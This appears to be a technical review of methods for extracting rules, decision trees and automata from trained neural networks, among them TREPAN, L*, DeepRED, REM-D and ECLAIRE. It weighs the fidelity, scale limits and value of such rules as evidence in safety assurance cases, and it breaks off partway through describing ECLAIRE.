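# Rule extraction from deep networks: data needs, limits of scale and use as assurance evidence

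## Rule extraction and assurance cases

Rule extraction produces explicit rules, decision trees or automata that describe the behaviour of a trained neural network. The people who have to approve, repair or rely on a network cannot tell how it will behave by reading its parameters, so extraction gives them a description they can read. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as finding a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". These two demands often conflict, because a description short enough to follow seldom matches a complicated network on every input.

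*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when S. I. Gallant, who had built expert systems (programs that give specialist advice) around neural networks, wrote a routine that turned a simple network into if-then rules so that the system could explain its conclusions. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) lists further uses from safety engineering, including hazard mitigation, traceability and operational verification. A developer putting a network into a vehicle or a machine may have to show an outside assessor that the result is acceptably safe, and can do so with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Extracted rules could be part of that evidence, provided the assessor knows how much they reveal about the network.

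### What a feedforward network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The input layer holds the features of one case, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a set of sensors. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and its own constant, the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum to produce its activation. One common activation function, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps the sum s to a value between 0 and 1. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each passes its activations to the next layer until the output layer produces, say, one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Training adjusts the weights and biases, over many examples, so that the outputs come closer to the correct ones.

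A network's weights are set by training rather than written by hand, and they do not specify which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. They give only a procedure for computing the output for one input at a time. Craven, writing about networks with hundreds or thousands of weights, attributed the difficulty of understanding them only partly to the number of weights. Hidden layers let the effect of one feature depend on the others, so raising a sensor reading may increase the output in one situation and decrease it in another, and no single weight captures this. Hidden units also tend to learn distributed representations, in which a meaningful feature corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Thirty years later, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the same obstacle in language models with billions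 of parameters, where a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Forms of rule

Most extracted rules have the form "if condition, then class". A rule for a boiler monitor might be "if temperature > 80 and pressure ≤ 3, then alarm". Each threshold applies to a single feature, so the rule covers a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. An oblique rule instead tests a weighted sum, such as "if 2 × temperature + 5 × pressure > 175, then alarm". This single condition draws a slanted boundary, which threshold rules could only approximate with many small boxes arranged in steps, but the reader has to interpret a sum of unlike quantities. Fuzzy rules replace sharp thresholds with words such as "high" and "low". A rule set is a collection of rules that together assign an output to inputs.

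A decision tree arranges such tests in a hierarchy. Classification starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test result, and ends at a leaf that gives the class. Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule. For recurrent networks, which process sequences and carry information from one step to the next, the natural target for extraction is a finite-state automaton, which consists of a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and incoming symbol. For example, an automaton with two states can track whether a string of 0s and 1s has so far contained an even number of 1s.

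An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, illustrate the form with a 2-of-3 expression. Take the conditions A, B and not C. The rule 2-of-{A, B, not C} stands for three conjunctions:

- A and B
- A and not C
- B and not C

The saving grows quickly with N. A 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 conjunctions of five conditions each.

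M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold, suit neural networks because a unit similarly adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. In a small example from Craven's thesis, a unit has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and it switches on when the total exceeds zero. If x1 is false, the total can be no higher than 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so the unit stays off. If x1 is true, the total starts at −3, and the remaining inputs must contribute more than 3, which happens exactly when at least two of the conditions x2, x3 and not x5 hold. The unit therefore computes "x1 and 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}", and x4 is irrelevant. Craven writes this out as three conjunctive rules, which match the unit on all 32 possible input combinations.

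In principle, the same is possible for any network whose inputs and outputs take a finite number of values, because a finite list of rules can cover every possible input. But 30 true-or-false inputs already have more than a billion possible combinations.

### The 1995 taxonomy and the measures of quality

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need classifying. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced a scheme, kept by later reviewers, that compares methods on five dimensions: the form of the rules (expressive power), how much the method uses the network's internals (translucency), whether it works on any network or requires a particular architecture or way of training (portability), the quality of the rules, and the computation needed to obtain them. Portability matters to an assessor who receives a finished network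 from a supplier.

Reviewers mostly group methods by translucency, or how much they use the network's internals. Black-box (pedagogical) extraction feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and fits rules to the pairs. Layer-based (decompositional) extraction writes rules for individual hidden and output units, then combines them into rules that run from input to output. Eclectic methods examine the internals but write rules directly from input to output. Black-box extraction works even when the network's weights are unavailable, but its rules are extrapolations for inputs between the sampled ones. Layer-based extraction uses more information about the network, but many of its methods treat each hidden unit as simply on or off, which misrepresents intermediate activations such as 0.5.

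Quality covers four measures. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the rules give the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which they give the correct output. Let R(x) be the output of the rules on input x, N(x) the output of the network and h(x) the correct output. Zhou's definitions then come to:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

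Researchers usually estimate accuracy and fidelity on a test set, so the figures apply only to inputs like those in the test set. A fidelity of 95% on daylight images does not show that the rules will match the network as closely on images taken at night. Consistency measures whether rules extracted under different training sessions classify the same examples alike.

Comprehensibility, how easily a person can understand the rules, has no comparable formula. Craven and Shavlik considered it problematic to measure and used size instead. They counted the internal nodes in a tree and the symbols in its tests, with an M-of-N test counting as N symbols. By that count, 2-of-{A, B, not C} has three symbols and the three equivalent conjunctions have six, but this doesn't show that a reader finds the M-of-N form twice as easy to understand. Size can at least identify the worst cases. *Re-interpreting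 Rules Interpretability* starts from the complaint that rule models often become too large and complex to understand, despite their reputation for being interpretable.

Fidelity and accuracy are easily confused but can differ widely. Suppose a network labels traffic lights as red or green, and we have two rule sets meant to describe it. One imitates the network closely (high fidelity), while the other labels more lights correctly (higher accuracy). The figures are invented for illustration.

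| Light | Correct | Network | Imitating rules | Accurate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | red | red |
| 2 | red | red | red | red |
| 3 | red | red | red | red |
| 4 | red | green | green | red |
| 5 | red | green | green | red |
| 6 | green | green | green | green |
| 7 | green | green | green | green |
| 8 | green | green | red | red |
| 9 | green | red | red | green |
| 10 | green | red | red | green |
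| Accuracy | | 6/10 | 5/10 | 9/10 |
| Fidelity | | | 9/10 | 5/10 |

The network makes two dangerous errors, labelling lights 4 and 5 green when they are red. An assessor who studies the imitating rules finds both errors. The accurate rules are worse for judging the network because they give the correct label, "red", in both rows. An assessor who studies them misses the errors and approves a network that will send a vehicle through a red light.

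Wherever the network is wrong, a rule set can either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity to the network, which Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Several research groups had reported extracted rules that generalised better than the network they came from. Zhou argues that the field had confused two goals. Someone who uses the network only to get an accurate and readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy and treat it as a defect if the rules outperform the network.

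The accuracy of the rules can differ from that of the network by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so at 99% fidelity the gap is at most one percentage point. This bound helps with average accuracy but reveals very little about particular errors. A rule set that copied the network everywhere except on light 4 would also score 9/10 for fidelity, and it would miss one of the two errors that matter. Assurance of a network requires fidelity first, but it also requires knowing on which inputs the rules and the network disagree.

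### Claim, argument and evidence

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) takes its definition of an assurance case from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. An assurance case starts with a top claim, for example that a machine is acceptably safe in its intended use. An argument breaks this claim into sub-claims and gives the reason they suffice. Evidence, such as test results or proofs, supports the sub-claims at the bottom. The case must also state its assumptions. In Adler and Klaes's example of an infrared camera that detects workers, the argument fails if a worker's clothing hides body heat, so the operator may have to restrict what people wear. An assurance case whose top claim concerns safety is called a safety case, and UK regulation makes safety cases mandatory for nuclear energy.

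For the traffic-light classifier, the claim might be that on the listed roads, in daylight, it mislabels fewer than one in 10,000 red lights as green. One sub-claim is that the test images represent the red lights the vehicle will meet. Another is that the error rate on such images is below one in 10,000. The evidence for the second could be a test on about 30,000 independently drawn red lights with no dangerous errors, which is roughly the number needed for 95% confidence. One assumption is that the camera stays clean.

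In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) express reliability claims as the probability of misclassification per random input. They weight each possible input by how likely it is to occur in operation, a distribution called the operational profile. The fidelity of extracted rules also needs to be measured on this distribution, because a figure from the wrong one supports no claim in the assurance case.

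Learned components make such claims hard to support. Adler and Klaes note that the strictest level in functional safety standards allows a failure probability of only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per demand, while classifiers on common tasks misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs. The standards' tables of approved measures also don't carry over to learned software, because they were written for hand-programmed software. Other kinds of evidence could therefore be useful, and extracted rules could contribute to the assurance case in three ways.

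An engineer could use formal verification to prove that a rule holds for the network on every input in some region. Alternatively, the developer could deploy the rules in place of the network, and the assurance argument would then depend on the rules' accuracy rather than their fidelity to the network. Reviewers could also look for suspicious conditions in the rules and target their tests there. This last use tolerates imperfect rules best, because a false alarm only wastes a test. It also provides the weakest evidence, since reviewers may find nothing suspicious only because the rules omit the fault.

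### The networks that the methods were built for

Whether rules can be extracted from a network for use in an assurance case depends on the network's size. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods, of which 78 describe the whole network and 3 describe only single decisions. The papers were concentrated in the 1990s, became less common afterwards and have increased again in recent years. El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude, with support from an earlier survey, that most of the methods were proposed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Hailesilassie's 2016 comparison of 14 algorithms similarly included only one, DeepRED, that targeted deep networks. ECLAIRE, a later layer-based method, addresses the exponential running time that limited DeepRED.

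El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend black-box methods for deep networks because these need only inputs and outputs, but add that the resulting rules are approximations and may describe the network incompletely or inaccurately. They doubt layer-based methods not only because of the resources they require, but more fundamentally because they assume that each hidden unit stands for something meaningful, which distributed representations call into question. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, also included other kinds of learned model and found 132 extraction methods. Their definition of extraction requires high fidelity, so a readable rule set that differs greatly from its model would not count.

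The 2023 review left convolutional networks, the standard design for images, to future work, and much of the newer research is outside its scope. Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyFOLD, a system that extracts rules from a trained convolutional network. The rules' conditions are the on-or-off states of filters in the last convolutional layer. NeSyFOLD then labels these with words, so a rule may classify an image as a bedroom if it shows a bed and a pillow and no sink. They also cover rules from vision transformers. Work on language models has largely focused on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) applies rule extraction in that setting, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the older problem of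 whether an extracted rule is true of the network.

When a rule refers to internal features, an assessor also has to check whether each feature's label describes what the network responds to. In the boiler rule, "temperature > 80" refers to a sensor reading, but "bed" in the bedroom rule refers to a filter's response, which a sofa may also trigger. The label can therefore be misleading even if the rule is faithful to the network.

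What an assessor may conclude about a network from its extracted rules depends on three questions. How much data does the extraction method need before its rules can be trusted on unseen inputs? How large can the network be before the rules become too numerous to read or too crude to match it? What do the rules prove about the network beyond agreement on the inputs tested?

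## Extracting rules from a network's outputs

Black-box extraction, which uses only a network's inputs and outputs, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the network on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a decision tree or rule set to these pairs, with the network's outputs in place of the correct answers.
4. Draw fresh inputs and count how often the rules and the network agree.

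The last step needs fresh inputs because the learner has already fitted the rules to the old ones, so measuring agreement on those would overstate fidelity. In the simplest methods, such as the baseline PedC5.0, the inputs in step 1 are the training data. But a trained network can label any input with very little computation, so an extraction method can also generate new inputs where the rules are still uncertain.

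The computation needed depends on how often the method runs the network and how large the rules become. The number of weights matters mainly because a larger network takes longer per run. If a method needs 20,000 runs, it takes 20 seconds at a millisecond per run and about half an hour at a tenth of a second. More complicated behaviour takes more computation, because the tree needs more tests to imitate it and the learner needs labelled inputs to choose each test. Some early methods skipped the learning and checked candidate rules against the network one by one. With n true-or-false features there are 3^n possible conjunctions, since each feature can appear as true, appear as false or not appear. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion candidates.

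### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN, a black-box method that extracts a decision tree, to work with any network regardless of its architecture or training. It begins with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test. To decide which leaf to replace, it gives each one a score:

score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured only on those inputs. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs at 95% fidelity scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. One that receives 10% at 60% fidelity scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. With this best-first order, a user can stop growing the tree at any size and still have tests where the expected gain was largest.

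For each test, TREPAN first finds the single condition with the highest information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the network's output. It then tries to turn this condition into an M-of-N test by adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M fixed or raising it by one. For example, it can extend 2-of-{A, B} to 2-of-{A, B, C} or 3-of-{A, B, C}.

The algorithm stops splitting a branch once the network has given the same output for enough inputs there. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs in the branch share one output, which takes roughly 50 to 60 identical outputs in a row. The network may therefore still output "green" for up to 5% of the inputs in a leaf labelled "red". The tree also stops growing at a size limit, which they set at 15 tests.

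### Refilling a branch that few examples reach

Ordinary tree learners run short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each test divides the training examples further. Suppose a boiler monitor has 1,000 training examples, and only five of them reach the branch "temperature > 80 and pressure ≤ 3". The network outputs "alarm" for four of these and "no alarm" for the fifth. Any sensor reading that is highest or lowest in the fifth example separates the two outputs perfectly. An irrelevant reading has a two in five chance of doing this, so about four out of ten irrelevant readings would look like perfect tests.

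TREPAN avoids this by generating more inputs. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing any test, so here it would generate 995 that satisfy the branch's conditions and label them with the network. The estimates become much more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the true alarm rate is 28% to 99% with four alarms from five inputs, but 77.5% to 82.5% with 800 alarms from 1,000.

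However, this precision applies only to inputs like the generated ones. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to its frequency in the training data, and ignores relations between features. Suppose that in this boiler high temperature and low pressure occur together only when a relief valve is open, so steam flow was high in all five real examples. Flow is low in most of the training data because the valve is usually closed, so most of the 995 generated inputs combine high temperature, low pressure and low flow, which never occur together in the real boiler. The network was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. Yet the generated inputs outnumber the real examples by 199 to 1, so they determine the next test.

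A later version of TREPAN re-estimates the feature distributions within a branch if the examples there differ significantly from the rest. A branch with only five examples rarely shows a significant difference, so it is the least likely to get realistic generated inputs, even though it depends on them most.

Generating more inputs often helps. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, found on one synthetic dataset that the extracted tree's fidelity rose with the number of generated inputs. In later experiments with TREPAN on six tasks, generated inputs clearly raised fidelity on three. But TREPAN did considerably better without them at diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where many features depend on each other. A developer with recorded sensor data can avoid this problem by querying the network with those recordings, which don't need correct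 labels because the network supplies the labels.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that fits a tree directly to the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
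| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, with an average of only 9 to 12 tests each. They are less convincing as descriptions of the networks. On both DNA tasks, the tree disagreed with the network on more test inputs than the network misclassified (14.3% against 9.4% for promoters, and 7.6% against 5.9% for protein-coding DNA). An assessor could therefore easily mistake an error of the tree for an error of the network.

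### Why greedy trees fail on XOR

TREPAN and C4.5 are greedy, meaning that at each step they choose the test that scores best without evaluating the tests that could follow. This fails when features matter only in combination. For example, a network might monitor two redundant switches, A and B, and report a fault when exactly one of them is on, a function called exclusive or (XOR). If all four combinations are equally common, the network reports a fault in 50% of cases overall, in 50% of cases with A on, and in 50% of cases with A off. Testing A therefore has zero information gain, and the same is true of B.

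If eight irrelevant readings are added, all ten features have a true gain of zero. Random variation in the sample then determines which one the learner tests first, and it picks a switch only about two times in ten. Generating more inputs doesn't help, because it brings all ten estimated gains closer to zero. If the learner tests A first, a test of B then classifies every input correctly. If it stops as soon as no test shows a gain, it returns a single leaf with 50% fidelity.

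M-of-N tests help a little. The test "at least one of A and B is on" has a gain of 0.31 bits, but TREPAN finds it only if its search starts from A or B. A more general remedy is to generate unbalanced inputs. If B is on in only 30% of them, the network reports a fault in 70% of cases with A on and 30% with A off, so A now looks useful. This helps the tree find an interaction between two switches, but the tree can still become very large when many features interact. Parity extends XOR to more inputs by testing whether an odd number of them are on. A tree with one feature per test needs 1,024 leaves to compute parity for ten inputs.

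### Learning an automaton by asking questions

By contrast, a two-state automaton can compute parity for strings of any length. Recurrent networks also read strings of any length, and many methods for extracting automata from them use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton from a teacher that answers two types of query. A membership query asks whether the teacher accepts a given string. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton misclassifies.

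Suppose a network has learnt to accept every string of 0s and 1s that does not contain 000. L* starts with the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The string 000 is a counterexample. L* takes endings from it and checks what the network does when they follow different beginnings:

| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
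|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

All four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states. Further membership queries supply the transitions. The row for 001, for example, is identical to the row for the empty string, so a 1 after 00 leads back to the start. The second proposal is correct. If a finite automaton can recognise the language and the teacher answers correctly, L* finds the smallest such automaton in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its size and the length of the longest counterexample.

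Answering a membership query takes one run of the network, but equivalence queries are difficult. There are infinitely many strings, and the network's state is a list of real numbers rather than one of a few fixed states, so no finite number of runs can show that a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. There may be no finite automaton that matches the network, in which case L* may never finish. The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to test random strings and accept the proposed automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them, but this can miss rare disagreements.

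Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replaced random testing with a directed search. They divided the space of hidden states into regions, treated each region as one state of a second automaton, and looked for strings on which it disagreed with the automaton L* had proposed. Running the network on such a string shows whether L*'s automaton needs correcting or the regions need refining. The method therefore uses some information from inside the network, and it cannot guarantee that the extracted automaton is equivalent to the network, since both automata may be wrong in the same way.

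Weiss and colleagues tried both approaches on a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses. With random testing, the extracted automaton handled nesting only to depth 2 and matched the network on 87.12% of the training strings. With the directed search, it reached depth 8 and 99.98%. They also tried a network that recognised simple e-mail addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings. The directed search quickly found that this network accepted strings with no @ sign, while random testing found no such error in 400 seconds. The extraction failed, as the last automaton had 134 states and was close to random on the training strings, but the errors were still real because the network had accepted the strings with no @ sign.

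L* also slows down with large alphabets, because it has to try every symbol from every state. With 100 states and 10 endings, a two-symbol alphabet requires about 2,000 table entries, while a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 50 million. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered black-box extraction effective for small alphabets but extremely slow for networks that process complicated data, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. One alternative is to learn from recorded runs instead of queries, as Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) do for very large or infinite alphabets in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

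### Verifying a recurrent network through its automaton

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used extraction to check networks against a specification. The specification is also an automaton, and it accepts every string that the network may accept. A fault is a string that the network accepts and the specification forbids. Their method combines extraction with checking:

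1. L* proposes an automaton for the network.
2. A model checker, a program that can compare two automata exhaustively, looks for a string that the proposal accepts and the specification forbids.
3. If there is one, the method runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the method reports a fault. Otherwise L* uses the string to correct the proposal.
4. If there is none, the method tests the network on random strings. If the network accepts a string that the proposal rejects, L* corrects the proposal. If this never happens, the method reports that the network satisfies the specification.

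They trained 30 networks on random automata, wrote 138 specifications for them and compared this combined method with two simpler ones. One only tested random strings, and the other extracted an automaton and then checked it.

| Method | Specifications with a fault found | Average time | Average length of faulty string | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
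| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Combined | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The combined method was the fastest, and its faulty strings were short enough to study. In 81 of its 109 cases, repeating a loop in the automaton produced a family of further faults. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also applied the method to seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, as in contact tracing. The networks had averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but for each one the method found a faulty sequence of two people in about a second or less.

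Every fault the method reports is a fault of the network, because step 3 runs the network on the string. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the exhaustive check in step 2 proves only that the automaton meets the specification, and only the random strings in step 4 connect the automaton to the network. With the settings in this experiment, a clean result means 99.95% confidence that fewer than one random string in 2,000 is a fault. The generator picked each symbol with equal probability and ended the string at random, so this figure may not apply to the strings the network receives in operation.

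Random testing supports the same kind of statement without an automaton. For an assessor, the automaton therefore speeds up the search for faults but does not strengthen the evidence when none are found. Random testing found a fault for 122 specifications and the combined method for 109, so the combined method missed a fault for at least 13.

Wang and colleagues proposed using extracted automata as a substitute for the correct answers when there is no specification. This is risky if the automaton comes from the network under test, because a faithful automaton reproduces the network's errors, so testing against it can't reveal them.

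### Automata and grammars from transformers

Transformers, the standard design for language models, have no state that they update symbol by symbol. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) adapted the approach of Weiss and colleagues by treating the activations just before the output layer as the state. They extracted Moore machines, which are automata with an output label on each state, from small one-layer transformers. The method recovered the intended machine whenever the transformer had learnt its language well.

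It also exposed a flaw in training. Some transformers were supposed to accept only strings of 1s, but their training data contained only valid strings, with no 0s, so they never learnt to reject a 0. On the last ten positions of the test strings, the extracted machines matched 100% of the transformers' predictions, and 0% of those predictions were correct. The extracted machines had no rejecting state, which explained the errors.

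The result for parity was misleading. The transformers made their first mistake after 17 symbols on average and were no better than chance at the end of 100-symbol strings. But in two of three runs the extracted machine was the correct parity machine, so it did not describe what the network did. This was presumably because the search for counterexamples had covered only short strings.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, found a larger gap of this sort. They worked with balanced parentheses of unlimited depth, which no finite automaton can recognise, and so extracted a grammar, a set of rules for building nested strings. Their method is fully black-box and uses random sampling for equivalence queries. From a transformer trained on balanced parentheses it extracted a grammar with two rules, which was exactly the intended one.

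Da Silva and Yovine built on an earlier method that never runs the network on unbalanced strings and records them as rejected. They added those runs, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 unbalanced strings. The learning algorithm chose these strings, so the result doesn't give an error rate for unbalanced strings in general. But each of the 9,535 is a real error that the two rules don't show, and an assessor who saw only the grammar would conclude that the transformer rejects all unbalanced strings.

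## Extracting rules through the hidden layers

A network that has learnt XOR must combine the two inputs somewhere before its output. Layer-based extraction looks for that combination in the activations of the hidden units.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, trained a small network on XOR, with two inputs and hidden layers of four and two units. This table lists the activations of one unit from each hidden layer:

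| A | B | Unit in layer 1 | Unit in layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.23 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | −0.37 | 0 |

Neither switch alone helps to predict the output, but a single threshold on the layer-2 unit predicts it perfectly. The output is 0 when the unit's activation is at most −0.37 and 1 otherwise. A greedy tree learner finds this threshold immediately, but a reader can't interpret "layer-2 unit ≤ −0.37", so the extraction method still has to translate it into conditions on A and B. The main methods differ in how they do this.

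### Replacing one condition at a time

Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, extended CRED, an older method for networks with one hidden layer, to networks with several. The resulting algorithm, DeepRED, works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer, and turn the tree into rules.
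3. For each condition in these rules, fit another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat step 3 until all conditions refer to the inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into each other, layer by layer, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

In the XOR network, "layer-2 unit ≤ −0.37" holds when the layer-1 unit is at most 0.22 or above 0.75. That unit is at most 0.22 only when both switches are off, and above 0.75 only when both are on. After substitution, the rules give output 0 when the switches match and 1 when they differ. The same procedure can describe a single hidden unit if the user cuts off the layers above it.

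Substitution is harder when a rule has several conditions. Zilke explains it with the rule "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1", where h1 and h2 are hidden units. Suppose h2 > 0.5 holds in three cases:

- x0 > 0.5
- x0 ≤ 0.5 and x1 = a
- x0 ≤ 0.5 and x1 = b

Suppose also that h1 ≤ 0.6 holds when x0 ≤ 0.4. Both conditions must hold for class 1, so DeepRED combines each of the three cases with x0 ≤ 0.4. It drops the case x0 > 0.5, which contradicts x0 ≤ 0.4. In the other two cases, x0 ≤ 0.5 is now redundant, which leaves the rules "if x0 ≤ 0.4 and x1 = a, then class 1" and "if x0 ≤ 0.4 and x1 = b, then class 1".

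Each condition multiplies the number of combinations. If a rule has four conditions and five rules can replace each one, the rule becomes 5^4 = 625 rules after one layer. If each replacement has two conditions, these 625 rules have eight conditions each. At the next layer, each of them could become 5^8 = 390,625 rules, for a total of about 244 million. Many of these rules are contradictory, but the algorithm has to generate them before it can delete them.

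*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) presents REM-D, a method designed to limit this growth. DeepRED fits the trees for all layers before it merges any rules. REM-D instead merges rules after each layer and immediately deletes contradictory ones, so it fits further trees only for the conditions that remain. It also uses C5.0, a faster successor to the tree learner C4.5.

Even with these changes, the running time of REM-D grows exponentially with the number of layers in the worst case. A tree fitted to n examples can contain up to n − 1 different tests, and each test needs its own tree one layer down. With k hidden layers, REM-D may therefore have to fit about (n − 1)^k trees for each class. For 1,000 examples and three hidden layers, that is about a billion trees. Real runs need far fewer because C5.0 prunes its trees.

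### Results with DeepRED and REM-D

Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks with various settings and allowed each run 10 GB of memory and 24 hours. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded one of these limits. All the runs that ran out of memory did so while merging rules.

The worst results came from a network with 784 inputs and only 15 hidden units, which distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits. One run produced 275,104 rules, and the computer could not finish measuring their fidelity within the 24 hours. Another run reached about 94% fidelity with 120,426 conditions in total. Black-box extraction with C4.5 reached the same fidelity with eight conditions.

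DeepRED did better on a task with five inputs, for which Zilke had generated the data from known rules. It extracted four rules with 12 conditions and about 93% fidelity, while the black-box method needed 35 rules and 265 conditions for about 92%. But the four rules don't mention x4 and x5, because DeepRED discarded them in a pruning step that tolerates some loss of accuracy. One of the original rules applies when x3 > x4 > x5, and it alone determines the class of about 7% of examples. The network was 99.4% accurate, so it must have learnt most of this rule. An assessor who read only the extracted rules would wrongly conclude that x4 and x5 have no effect.

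DeepRED's most impressive result was for parity with eight inputs. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network on all the others, while the black-box method never did better than chance. The network computed XOR for pairs of inputs and then combined the results in pairs, so DeepRED could learn each small XOR separately. The data therefore had to include the four combinations of each pair, but not every combination of all eight inputs.

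However, Zilke had set the weights of this network by hand, so that each pair of inputs had its own hidden units. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained networks with the same number of units in each layer and could not repeat the result. The extracted rules were never more than 50% accurate on unseen inputs. Training had not produced the separate hidden units for each pair that DeepRED had exploited.

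González and colleagues then trained networks on 20 logical functions with up to 14 inputs, until each network computed its function perfectly. Given between 10% and 50% of the possible inputs, DeepRED produced rules that were not significantly better than those of C4.5. When the researchers removed many of each network's connections and retrained it before extraction, DeepRED beat C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions with 25% of the inputs, although it still failed on parity. But these rules describe the retrained network, so an assessor could use them only if the developer deployed that network instead of the original.

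Shams and colleagues applied REM-D to two networks that classify breast tumours from the activity of about 1,000 genes. Each network had hidden layers of 128 and 16 units. From the network that predicts whether a tumour is ductal or lobular, REM-D extracted a median of 137 rules with 88.4% fidelity. From the one that predicts whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, it extracted 103 rules with 92.6% fidelity. Both extractions took less than three minutes.

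The rules are plausible when checked against medical knowledge. Lobular tumours typically have low activity of the gene CDH1, and close to 80% of the rules for lobular tumours that mention CDH1 require its activity to be low. However, the fidelity of 88.4% is less impressive than it looks, because ductal tumours make up 91.3% of the data. The single rule "always ductal" would therefore be more accurate than both the extracted rules (88.6%) and the network (88.2%).

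### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced whole premises instead of single conditions. A premise is the complete "if" part of a rule. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, goes through the hidden layers one at a time:

1. Fit rules that predict the network's output from the activations in the layer.
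2. Take the premise of one of these rules, such as "unit 3 > 0.5 and unit 7 ≤ 0.2", and record for each training example whether it holds.
3. Fit rules that predict directly from the inputs whether the premise holds.
4. Keep the rules that predict that it does, and give them the class of the original rule.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every premise in the layer.

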